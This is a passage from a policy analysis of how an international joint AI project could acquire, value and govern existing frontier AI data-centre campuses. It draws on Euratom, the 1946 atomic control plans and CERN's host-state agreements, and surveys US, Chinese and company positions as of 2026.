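States could write a similar rule for chips. Every accelerator would become the joint project's property when it arrived at a large campus, and the AI company would keep the right to use it. The project would then own $26 billion of hardware at the example campus without raising the money to buy it, and the company would bear the loss in value as the chips aged.

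The right to use chips could not be "unlimited," however. When a power company burns uranium in a reactor, it is using the material as intended, and the danger is that someone diverts it. But a chip can be used for forbidden work without leaving its rack, so the right of use would have to cover only approved work, and inspectors would have to check that work.

Chips also have more debt secured against them than the Euratom model allows for. CoreWeave's lenders can demand early repayment if their claim on important assets stops being valid, and a treaty that transferred ownership might invalidate that claim. States could avoid this by preserving the lenders' claim but requiring them to sell the assets only to a buyer the joint project approved.

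With those changes the model could work, but legal title to the chips would add less than it seems to. It would settle who gets them if the AI company goes bankrupt or the campus closes, but it would not stop anyone in the building from starting a training run. The IAEA's group also thought title was optional when it considered guarantees of nuclear fuel supply, writing that the agency might hold title to the fuel but would more likely arrange back-up agreements with supplier countries.

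### The 1946 plans and the dispute over order

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed a much more extensive transfer of ownership than Euratom's. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, and own and run the plants that made material for bombs. Nations and companies could do less dangerous work under licence, including running power reactors on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it harder to use in weapons. The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its territory, other states would still have plants on theirs.

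The large plants that existed in 1946 were American, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state. The report envisaged handing them over in stages. The US would first share the information that other governments needed to judge the plan. The Authority would take control of raw materials early on, and of the American plants and bombs later. The report left the exact timetable to negotiation and did not require the US to stop making bombs at the start.

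Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and added punishments, which no great power could veto, for states that broke the rules. The US would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Scheinman calls this the earliest and most far-reaching version of the multinational approach, but by 1981 he considered such solutions politically unrealistic.

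Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. They could negotiate controls afterwards.

Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's timetable would have opened Soviet mines and territory to an international body while the US still had the bomb. Gromyko's would have had the US destroy its weapons before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

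The Soviet government also objected because it expected the US and friendly countries to have a majority in the Authority, would not give up its veto over punishment, and saw foreign ownership of its nuclear industry as interference in its economy. It was also developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, so a better timetable might not have changed its answer. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1948 the Soviet delegation offered to bring a ban and a control treaty into force at the same time, but it still rejected international ownership, and the talks failed.

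A joint AI project that included the US and China could face the same dispute. The US would be reluctant to hand over New Carlisle before it could verify Chinese limits, and China would be reluctant to admit inspectors while American companies still controlled the largest campuses. The US could transfer the campus one building at a time, each in return for a step that inspectors had confirmed in China. Commercial lenders already use a similar approach, and Epoch AI reports that the lenders for Anthropic's TPUs release their money in about 16 stages as the hardware arrives.

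### What the example campus would be worth

A transfer in stages takes longer, and the campus loses value throughout. At Ispra, about 19 months passed between signature and handover. The table shows how much value the example campus would lose over the same period if all its chips were new at signature.

| Basis for the price | At signature | 19 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $38 billion | $38 billion |
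| Book value | $38 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Income from selling the computing until the chips are four years old | About $50 billion | About $21 billion |

A price based on what the owners paid is the easiest to check, since they have invoices, but it ignores the age of the assets. Published cost figures can also mislead. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that a draft of the filing put the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and calculates that the Anthropic contract would repay this in under a month. That is only $2.7 billion per gigawatt, so the draft figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, while the contract pays for their use. A joint project should ask for the costs of the land, buildings and chips separately.

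Book value is cost minus depreciation. On a five-year straight-line life, an asset loses one sixtieth of its cost each month, so 19 months removes about 32% of the chips' book value. For the example campus's servers and network, that is $8.2 billion out of $26 billion. The rest of the campus would lose another $1.3 billion if the owner wrote it off over 15 years. (This slightly overstates the loss, because land doesn't wear out.)

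The parties would probably argue over how long the chips last. Epoch AI finds that a 1 GW data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. In the 19-month example, the servers and network would be worth $12.3 billion with a three-year life and $20.1 billion with a seven-year life. The value of shares in the vehicle would be even more sensitive to chip life. If the vehicle repaid its $17 billion debt evenly over five years, it would still owe $11.6 billion at handover. Its equity would be worth about $6.2 billion if the chips last five years, but only $0.7 billion if they last three.

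Expected income gives the widest range. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month at first. Its monthly income could fall into the tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips, which they assume happens every four years. They think a 1 GW site's finances are proportionally similar, so the example campus would start at about $2 billion a month.

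Suppose a campus earns $24 billion in rent in the first year, and the rent falls by a third each year after that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts running costs at $0.9 billion a year. After those costs, and at the 6% discount rate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, four years of rent would be worth about $50 billion at the start. If the rent held steady, the four years would be worth about $82 billion.

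Actual contracts vary almost as much. At the price per chip that Anthropic pays SpaceX, the example campus's 490,000 chips would bring in $1.9 billion a month. At Google's price they would bring in $4.1 billion, probably because Google's share has newer chips. If customers can leave on 90 days' notice, only about $6 billion of the campus's first-year income would be certain at any time.

Lenders seem willing to count on revenue from after existing contracts end. *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026) describes a five-year loan backed by customer contracts that average about three years. The law firm, which advised CoreWeave, takes this as a sign that lenders are confident in long-term demand for GPUs. However, lenders are repaid before owners, so their confidence is weaker evidence for the price an owner should receive.

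The developer and the vehicle could not claim the full computing income, because they receive only rent. On Epoch AI's assumptions about lifespans and the cost of capital, rents of about $7.8 billion a year would recover their $38 billion. The AI company receives the rest of the computing income. A joint project would have to pay for that share only if it ended the company's lease and used or sold the computing itself.

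An owner might quote a much higher figure that includes profits on chips nobody has bought yet, but the joint project shouldn't pay for those profits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the life-cycle value of a 100 MW site at roughly $10 billion, which would suggest about $100 billion for the example campus. Their figure covers twelve years of operation plus a value for the business afterwards. An agreement to limit AI might never let a private owner use the chips it had yet to buy.

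Book value seems the best starting point for pricing a campus that changes hands voluntarily. The parties should agree on a formula when they sign and apply it on the day of handover. If the price were fixed instead, the old owners could delay the handover to keep collecting income, and the joint project would pay the full sum for older chips. A price that falls every month as the equipment depreciates removes most of the incentive to delay. It also gives the owners a reason to keep replacing worn-out equipment, since new equipment would raise the price.

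Depreciation doesn't account for how fast the rest of the world is adding computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November it estimated that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the year. If that pace held for the 19 months from signature to handover, the campus's share of the world's capacity would fall to little more than a fifth of what it was at signature.

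Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times in a year, which suggests that older chips are falling behind most quickly at that work. Newer chips may widen the gap. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by July. Demand is also rising, and Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, so rents may not fall as fast as supply grows. But steady rents would do little for governments that want a lasting share of the world's computing.

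### Paying for replacement chips

The purchase price covers only the first set of chips. If a new set also costs $26 billion and lasts four years, the example campus needs about $6.5 billion a year for replacements, roughly seven times its running costs. A cap on the campus's computing capacity could reduce replacement spending, because each newer chip has more capacity and the campus would be allowed fewer of them.

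To buy a campus outright, the members would have to pay from their own funds or borrow. Borrowing is easy for a campus with commercial customers. A campus that gave most of its computing to public research would have less income to offer lenders, so the members would probably have to guarantee the debt, much as Broadcom does for Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that the largest group of lenders with Broadcom's support receives 5.75% interest, while those without it receive 8.5%. Because the supported lenders are also repaid first, the guarantee itself saves at most 2.75 percentage points of interest, or about $470 million a year on $17 billion of debt.

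If the joint project bought shares instead, the owning company would borrow for new chips, but its lenders might still ask the members for a guarantee. Under a licence, the owner would decide whether to replace the chips. It might spend the money on a campus it did not share, unless the licence set a minimum capacity for each year.

A rule modelled on Euratom's would leave the cost with the AI company as long as it stayed at the campus, and the members would contribute no cash. In return, the company would presumably want most of the computing, and it might also want to operate the campus.

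Governments that aren't ready to promise money for a second set of chips have little reason to buy the land and buildings. They could lease the campus for the life of its current chips and decide whether to fund the next set before the lease ends.

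## Agreeing terms with the host state

A joint project could agree a price with every owner of a campus and still be unable to use it, because the campus would remain under the law of the state where it stands. The host can block the transfer. If it allows the transfer, it still controls the power grid, visas, export licences and the police. A site agreement would limit how the host may use those powers. Nobody has asked a government to sign one for an AI campus, but the statements and actions of several governments in 2026 suggest how they would respond.

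### The United States

New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene are all in the US, so its position matters most. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told other governments that the US totally rejects "global governance of AI" and urged them to build AI infrastructure within their own borders and under their own control (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In September President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He told the United Nations that the US would watch AI through its own Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

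The same administration is willing to talk. At the Indian summit where Kratsios spoke, the US joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the Delhi Declaration. Brookings considers this notable because the US had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit in Paris. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a US-China government dialogue on AI. Asked about guardrails afterwards, Trump said they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing but that "we want to have some", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

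That dialogue has so far produced a plan for warnings. In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). By November the two sides were setting up a direct channel for this, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which quotes a speech by Bessent. The plan suggests that both governments take the risks seriously, but a warning channel does not move any campuses, models or engineers, and agreeing to one does not indicate that either government would share a site.

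The US government's actions in June 2026 are better evidence. On 2 June a White House order set up a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models, lasting up to 30 days. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein. Access returned on 1 July.

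The US government did not publish its order to Anthropic. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often used that power over chip exports to China, but this order applied to every foreign national, including those living in the US. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had stretched rules on transferring technology to cover merely using a model.

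An order like this could disable a joint project without taking its property. Suppose several governments owned the example campus and had trained a model there. If the US barred foreign nationals from using the model, the project's foreign engineers could not work with it even inside the building, and the other member governments could not run it from abroad, though they would keep their title and votes.

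The government has since kept its influence over releases. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI limited the 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it broadly. The review framework is still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unresolved whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A joint project would need an answer before signing anything, because its purpose is to share models with other governments.

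Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes the view that American frontier models are increasingly "treated as strategic assets". That attitude could easily outlast the current administration, because the security worries behind it don't depend on one party's dislike of international bodies. But within ten days the US government went from disavowing licences to imposing one, so its public statements are a poor guide to what it would do after a serious AI accident.

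The main American alternative to wider international arrangements is Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership that the US launched in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, and members get access to shared investment opportunities. According to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, the State Department has drafted a letter to the 35 governments that signed a related statement on AI. The draft warns that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, and an American official made clear that this meant China's initiatives. Reuters could not establish whether or when the department would send the letter.

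If the letter reflects settled policy, it makes any joint project that includes both the US and China harder to set up. Forethought's plan, for example, would let China buy in after the founders had started. The US would then have to invite its main rival into a shared campus while telling Kazakhstan, the only country known so far to have joined both camps, to choose one.

### China

Chinese officials are much more supportive of international cooperation than US officials. Geopolitechs explains that China wants the United Nations to play the central role in AI governance and wants rules to rest on broad consensus, whereas the US has avoided endorsing a UN-centred approach. When the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the new dialogue, its spokesman said the two countries should work together on both developing and governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental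 dialogue on AI* (2026).

In July 2026 Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its 29 member countries include no major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. The organisation promotes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

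A country can give away model weights without giving anyone a say over the campus that trained them, so the new organisation is weak evidence that China would share a site. China may also start sharing fewer models. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Chinese government is considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's leading ones.

The dialogue with the US has not required either side to give up much. An earlier round in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, ended without a joint statement or a specific project, although both sides called the talks constructive. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, considers the safety of frontier models the most natural subject for cooperation, since neither country wants an AI to act in ways its makers did not intend. But he notes that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's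 software, have military or intelligence value, and he doubts that either country will give up the ability to do such things. A large campus provides much of that ability, so the same doubt applies to giving up control of one.

### The Gulf states, Europe and middle powers

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want very large campuses and have the money to build them, but they need American chips. That need has made the UAE willing to accept American conditions on a site in its own territory. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, has kept more independence. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes two Saudi projects. Amazon would run the cloud services in one, while HUMAIN would own and run the other, a planned 500 MW cluster of Nvidia chips.

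European governments come closest to accepting joint control of computing, since EuroHPC already owns supercomputers that national centres host. But those machines were joint projects from the start. European governments mostly want more national control in their dealings with American companies. Chavez cites France's Bleu, a cloud venture with Microsoft, and a German venture between T-Systems and Google, both of which place American technology under local rules. A French or German government that has worked to bring a data centre under its own law may be reluctant to exempt it again for a joint project.

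Other middle powers have mainly asked for rules or access. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called at the UN for regulation of AI and large technology companies. India used its summit to present itself as a counterweight to the US and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reports. These governments would have a strong reason to join a project that offered them computing time. They would lose little by supporting it, because none of them has a campus of New Carlisle's size to give up.

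### The UAE–US campus

The closest precedent for foreign conditions on a national AI campus is in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the US unveiled plans for a 5 GW campus, with a 1 GW first phase, under a technology agreement between their governments (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, an Emirati AI company that the state effectively controls, leads the project with American partners. The first phase is called Stargate UAE.

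The builders of the UAE–US AI campus have finished the two buildings that will provide its first 200 MW, Nagraj reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). That is a fifth of the first phase and 4% of the full plan. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* says the buildings are now entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before normal use.

Chavez sets out who was expected to hold each part of the campus as of October 2025, when the two governments were still negotiating:

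| Part of the campus | Who holds it | What the US government can forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power supply | G42, which builds through its subsidiary Khazna | Very little directly |
| Chips | G42 for its own systems; American firms for theirs | Their export, and any use that breaks the export licence |
| Models, software and cloud services | American firms such as OpenAI and Oracle, which also run them | Foreign access, if it repeated the June 2026 order |
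| Staff and other equipment | The operators | Chinese staff and technology, under the expected licence terms |

The licences were also expected to require activity logs and allow American officials to inspect. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with about 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American companies operating there. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, a full year's quota would use about 1 GW of power, so the US could decide each year whether the campus grew by another phase.

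Actual approvals have been smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By the same ratio, these would use about 70 MW, roughly a third of what the first two buildings can supply. To fill both buildings, G42 would need another licence or American tenants with their own licences.

The US therefore has a strong veto over a campus that it neither owns nor occupies, but the veto weakens once the chips arrive. Chavez warns that without clear legal terms, the host's sovereignty over the buildings may override American influence over what happens in them. Under export licences, the US also sees little of how an operator allocates computing time or trains models. If something goes wrong, the main remedy is to revoke a licence, which would come after the harm was done and be very damaging politically.

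Chavez also describes a slower way to lose control, which he calls drift. An operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and one more building. Each step looks minor and none triggers a new review, but the site ends up far larger than the one officials approved. A site agreement for a converted campus should therefore state a maximum capacity for the whole site and require the members' approval for any increase. That would also help enforce a facility cap.

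A smaller deal in the UAE has firmer terms. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a board seat and signed an assurance agreement that both governments helped to shape. Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's data centres. A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to check compliance, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement when Chavez wrote.

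The Emirati case shows that a state will accept foreign inspectors and limits on its own campus when it gets something it can't get elsewhere. Foreign governments have less to offer in return for similar terms on an American campus, because the US already has the chips, the developers and most of the world's AI computing. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which supplies machines to make them, could in theory attach similar conditions to their exports, but they would be pressuring a country that Taiwan in particular relies on for its defence.

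### CERN as a precedent

Supporters of a joint AI project often point to CERN, whose agreements with its two host states have worked for about seventy years. Twelve European countries signed its founding convention in 1953. In 1955 CERN made an agreement with the Swiss government on its legal status. As the laboratory expanded into France, CERN and the French government signed a similar agreement in 1965 and revised it in 1972. A 2004 protocol sets out CERN's privileges and immunities in its member states.

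CERN built new machines near Geneva for open science rather than taking over a strategic site, and Switzerland gave up land for a laboratory that did not yet exist. CERN's convention describes the first two particle accelerators it was to build. It limits the organisation to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character", rules out work for military requirements, and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

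This greatly weakens the analogy with CERN. We can't learn from CERN's history whether a state would hand over a running campus that it considers vital to its security. Euratom's experience is more relevant, and France and Germany refused when it asked for Grenoble and Karlsruhe. CERN was also easier to trust because a physicist from any member state could see what the accelerators were doing. An AI campus could not offer the same reassurance, since it would have to keep its model weights secret.

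CERN's agreements are still useful as templates, because most of their clauses deal with problems that any international organisation has with its host, whatever work it does.

### The clauses of a site agreement

The first clause gives the joint project legal personality, which it should have before it takes title. CERN has this status in all its member states under its convention. In the US, a 1945 statute allows the president to recognise an international organisation by executive order, and also to withdraw that recognition. A treaty would be safer, but it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which a project with Chinese members would struggle to get.

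Host officials may not enter CERN's buildings without the director-general's consent, though the 2004 protocol presumes consent in a fire or similar emergency. At an AI campus, this rule would stop the host's agents from entering and copying the weights, but it would also let the project keep out inspectors meant to check for forbidden training. The agreement should therefore name the inspectors and let them enter at any hour without asking permission.

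The most dangerous provision to copy from the same protocol is an exception that preserves each state's right to take precautions for its own security and asks the state to contact CERN as soon as circumstances allow to agree on the measures. This poses little risk to CERN but would put an AI campus at risk. Anthropic said that the order of June 2026 cited national security authorities, and under the CERN wording a host could issue another such order without breaking the site agreement. A narrower clause might allow emergency measures for only a few days unless the other members or an arbitrator agreed to extend them.

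Immunity from lawsuits protects CERN's work and property from national courts. Full immunity would make it harder for an AI campus to borrow, because lenders want to be able to seize the chips if the borrower doesn't pay. The project would have to waive immunity in its loan contracts or have its members guarantee the debt. In the US, it might have less immunity to begin with. The Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that a 1945 statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which generally leaves them open to suits over commercial activity such as selling computing time.

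CERN pays no direct taxes on its official activities, and its staff pay an internal tax on their CERN salaries instead of national income tax. A similar exemption for an AI campus would involve larger sums. A local tax of 1% on the original cost of the example campus would raise $380 million a year, although developers often negotiate discounts. If a treaty removed most of this income, the county would have good reason to oppose the transfer. To replace the lost tax, the project could make an agreed annual payment to the local authorities. It could also pay ordinary tax on any computing it sold to companies.

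The convention forbids CERN's staff to take instructions from any government and requires members to respect the international character of their work. Staff have immunity only for what they do in their jobs. An AI campus would need all of this, as well as work permits and a rule about nationality. The host will want to vet people who have access to frontier models. It could be allowed to object to a named person, for stated reasons and within a fixed time, but not to exclude all nationals of a member state. Any ban on access by foreign nationals would have to exempt the project's staff.

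Policing is harder at an AI campus than at a physics laboratory. CERN runs its own guards and fire service, and French and Swiss law apply on their own sides of the border. CERN can invite the police in to investigate a theft. But if someone steals model weights from an AI campus, the police may want to seize the servers as evidence, which would give the host state the weights. The agreement could require investigators to examine equipment on the site, with people from at least two other member states present.

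Under a three-way agreement signed in 2010, the French and Swiss authorities jointly oversee radiation protection and the safety of installations at CERN, which remains responsible for both. This arrangement is a good template for fire safety, electrical safety and air pollution at an AI campus, but it works less well for tests of AI models. If the US applied its 30-day review to a model from the joint project, it would see the model up to a month before the other members. The agreement should give this early access to all members on the same day or to none of them.

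Disputes between CERN's member states go to the International Court of Justice if the council can't settle them and the states don't choose another method. CERN uses arbitration for disputes with its host states, and an international tribunal hears complaints from staff. These procedures can take years, and the campus's chips would lose value meanwhile, so a host could do great damage even if it eventually lost its case. Arbitrators should be able to order the host to keep supplying power, permits and connections until they decide.

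### What CERN's agreements do not supply

A campus needs guaranteed electricity, which no legal status provides. CERN gets most of its power from the French grid. During the 2022 energy crisis, it ended the year's experiments two weeks early and planned to run for 20% less time in 2023. CERN uses about 1.3 TWh in a typical year when its accelerators are running, and the example campus would use eight or nine times as much at full load. In a shortage, the host government would find it hard to protect supply to such a large customer while asking voters to turn off their heating.

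A smaller country would find it even harder to supply the power. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The site agreement should specify who loses power first and how much notice the campus gets. On-site generators would help, provided the project also controls their fuel supply. Cooling water raises the same issues, though a campus can reduce its needs by recirculating water in a closed system.

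The project must also be able to import replacement chips. A host could delay them through customs or tariffs, and the exporting states could refuse licences. Today's supply depends partly on temporary deals between the US and China. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the US had eased some controls on AI chips, while China had suspended export controls on rare earths and critical minerals only until November 2026. Members that make chips or chipmaking equipment could promise to license exports to the campus for as long as it stayed within the agreed capacity.

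Most members would use the campus from abroad, so they would depend on its network links. The host could slow or cut those links while leaving every machine running, and the campus would then serve only local users. Separate cables with different operators would make an accident less likely to isolate the site, but they would not protect against a government that ordered all the operators to disconnect.

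Governments negotiating with each other can easily overlook local consent. The canton of Geneva held a referendum on CERN in June 1953, and voters approved it by 16,539 to 7,332. An AI campus might win less support today. The Center for American Progress observes that public distrust of AI increasingly takes the form of anger at data centres. Ispra's neighbours resented its effect on property prices for decades even though it employed many people, and a data centre employs few once built. A joint project could offer residents lower electricity bills or part of its annual payment, and should probably do so before the treaty reaches parliament.

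Finally, the site needs military defence. Unlike CERN, which has no military value and needs no air defences, a campus that trains frontier models could be a target in a war. Abu Dhabi, for example, lies just across the Gulf from Iran, which has been at war with the US and Israel this year. Only the host has forces nearby, but those forces could also occupy the campus. The agreement can keep them outside the fence in peacetime and require the host to tell all members before it sends them in.

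### What the host could still cut off

Even with all these clauses, a host would keep considerable power over the campus:

| What the host controls | How soon a cut would hurt | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At once, or when batteries and fuel run out | Generators and stored fuel on the site |
| Network links | At once for users abroad | Important data and models also held in other member states |
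| Foreigners' access to models | Within a day, judging by June 2026 | A permanent exemption for members and staff |
| Cooling water | Hours or days, depending on the system | Storage or closed-loop cooling |
| Visas and work permits | Weeks or months | Permits that last for several years |
| Imports of chips and parts | Months | A stock of spares and licences granted in advance |

Stored fuel and spare parts can keep a campus running for a while if its supplies are cut off, but they don't make it independent, because a site that uses more than 1 GW can't run on stored fuel for long. Keeping copies of the models in other member states would give members more protection, since they could continue using the models after a cutoff, but each copy would be another target for theft.

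Fear of a cut-off could also discourage governments from joining. After the June order, a technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could disable their access (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A member state would commit far more money than most customers do and could not switch suppliers as easily.

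The agreement can at least make it expensive for the host to cut off essential services. If the host stopped one for longer than a set period, it could owe the other members their shares of the campus's book value. The host might refuse to pay, so it should deposit part of the money in another country when it signs. Members could also pay for the campus in instalments and stop paying if the host broke the terms. This would be simpler and would not depend on winning a case against the host.

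## The companies' position and their role after the transfer

A site agreement binds the host state, but most of the people who know how to run the campus work for companies. These employees could leave, or the companies could use the proceeds of the sale to build another campus. A joint project therefore needs the companies' cooperation even after it has paid them. So far, AI developers have mostly asked governments for inspectors, common standards and more public computing, none of which requires a company to give up a site.

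### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI wants an international inspecting agency. The idea goes back to 2023, when its leaders suggested that superintelligence might need a body like the IAEA. In the same statement they wanted the public to set the limits of such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In June 2026 the company's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, again called for an international organisation, which would coordinate the leading AI efforts and could slow them down. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, has suggested that such a body might include China, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

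Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He asked for common standards that would let countries verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In the same month, Lehane said that global standards should cover when development must slow or stop (2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

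OpenAI's newest proposal is more specific about what to limit but less specific about enforcement. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The companies would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The limit would apply to models rather than campuses, so a developer could comply without shrinking or sharing any campus.

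Altman treats a joint research centre as a separate option from an agency like the IAEA, which he prefers. In October, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had described three possible paths to his staff, including these two. 龙's Chinese summary, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, gives the details. The "Demis plan", named after DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, would create a body like CERN that in effect merged the main AI companies or combined their output, and gave new models to cooperating countries. On the third path, which Altman called obviously bad, one company would take away all its competitors' chips. He said OpenAI had to decide within a year which path to promote, but could not let its competitors gain on it in the meantime.

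The Demis plan comes closest to conversion, because a merged company would presumably need its members' campuses. Demis Hassabis first suggested it about ten years ago, and in early 2025 he again called for a "CERN for AGI". But he described a research collaboration, which leaves it unclear what would happen to Google's data centres.

Anthropic has focused on national regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, calls for an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator that would require independent tests and could block a model's release. He adds that governments may need stricter measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material that can be made into weapons. Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill that, as 龙 describes it, would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of AI that might cause more than $1 billion of damage, or kill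 or seriously injure more than 50 people. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, oppose such rules, arguing that they would place too heavy a burden on newer developers.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to open by early 2027. It would support independent assessors working inside each developer, though the companies disagree on whether the authority should run tests itself. Of the current plans, this is probably the most useful to a joint project, because assessors who had worked inside the companies would know what to look for when one of those companies ran a converted site.

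| Company | Inspection or standards | Joint research centre | Handing over a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wants an international agency | One of Altman's three paths, but not his preference | No offer found |
| Anthropic | Wants national testing with power to block releases | No statement found | No statement found |
| Google DeepMind | Google is helping to set up the industry authority | Hassabis has supported one | No statement found |
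| Meta | Opposes Anthropic's draft bill | No statement found | No statement found |
| Microsoft | Proposed in 2023 that governments license data centres for the most capable models | No statement found | No statement found |
| xAI; Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers; Crusoe and Oracle | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |

The gaps in the table are weak evidence of opposition. Some of these companies may have stated their positions in less prominent places, and an owner who might sell a campus has little reason to discuss terms in public.

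### Public computing without a transfer

OpenAI has also made several proposals for public computing and public ownership in the US. Its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) proposed a national reserve that would secure long-term access to computing by contract. According to CIOL's *Let the market decide*, Altman said in November 2025 that governments could build and own computing capacity, but he rejected public guarantees for private data centres. In a May letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026) asked for computing "available under government control" for national security work.

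In July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a stake in the company itself, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Like the government's stake in Intel, this one would give it little say over any particular decision, including how a campus is used.

Each of these plans involves only one government and would either add public capacity or give the state a financial interest. They show that OpenAI accepts the idea of a state owning large computing sites and deciding what they do. A joint project could start from that, but it would involve transferring a site that OpenAI or a competitor already depends on, which would be much less attractive to OpenAI.

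### What each party stands to lose

The AI company has the most to lose from a transfer. If the example campus earned $24 billion in its first year, the company would lose the roughly $15 billion left after $7.8 billion in rent and $0.9 billion in running costs. It would also lose the chips on which it planned to train its next model, and might lose its lead as a result. If the joint project got a usable copy of the model weights, the company would lose its main product too.

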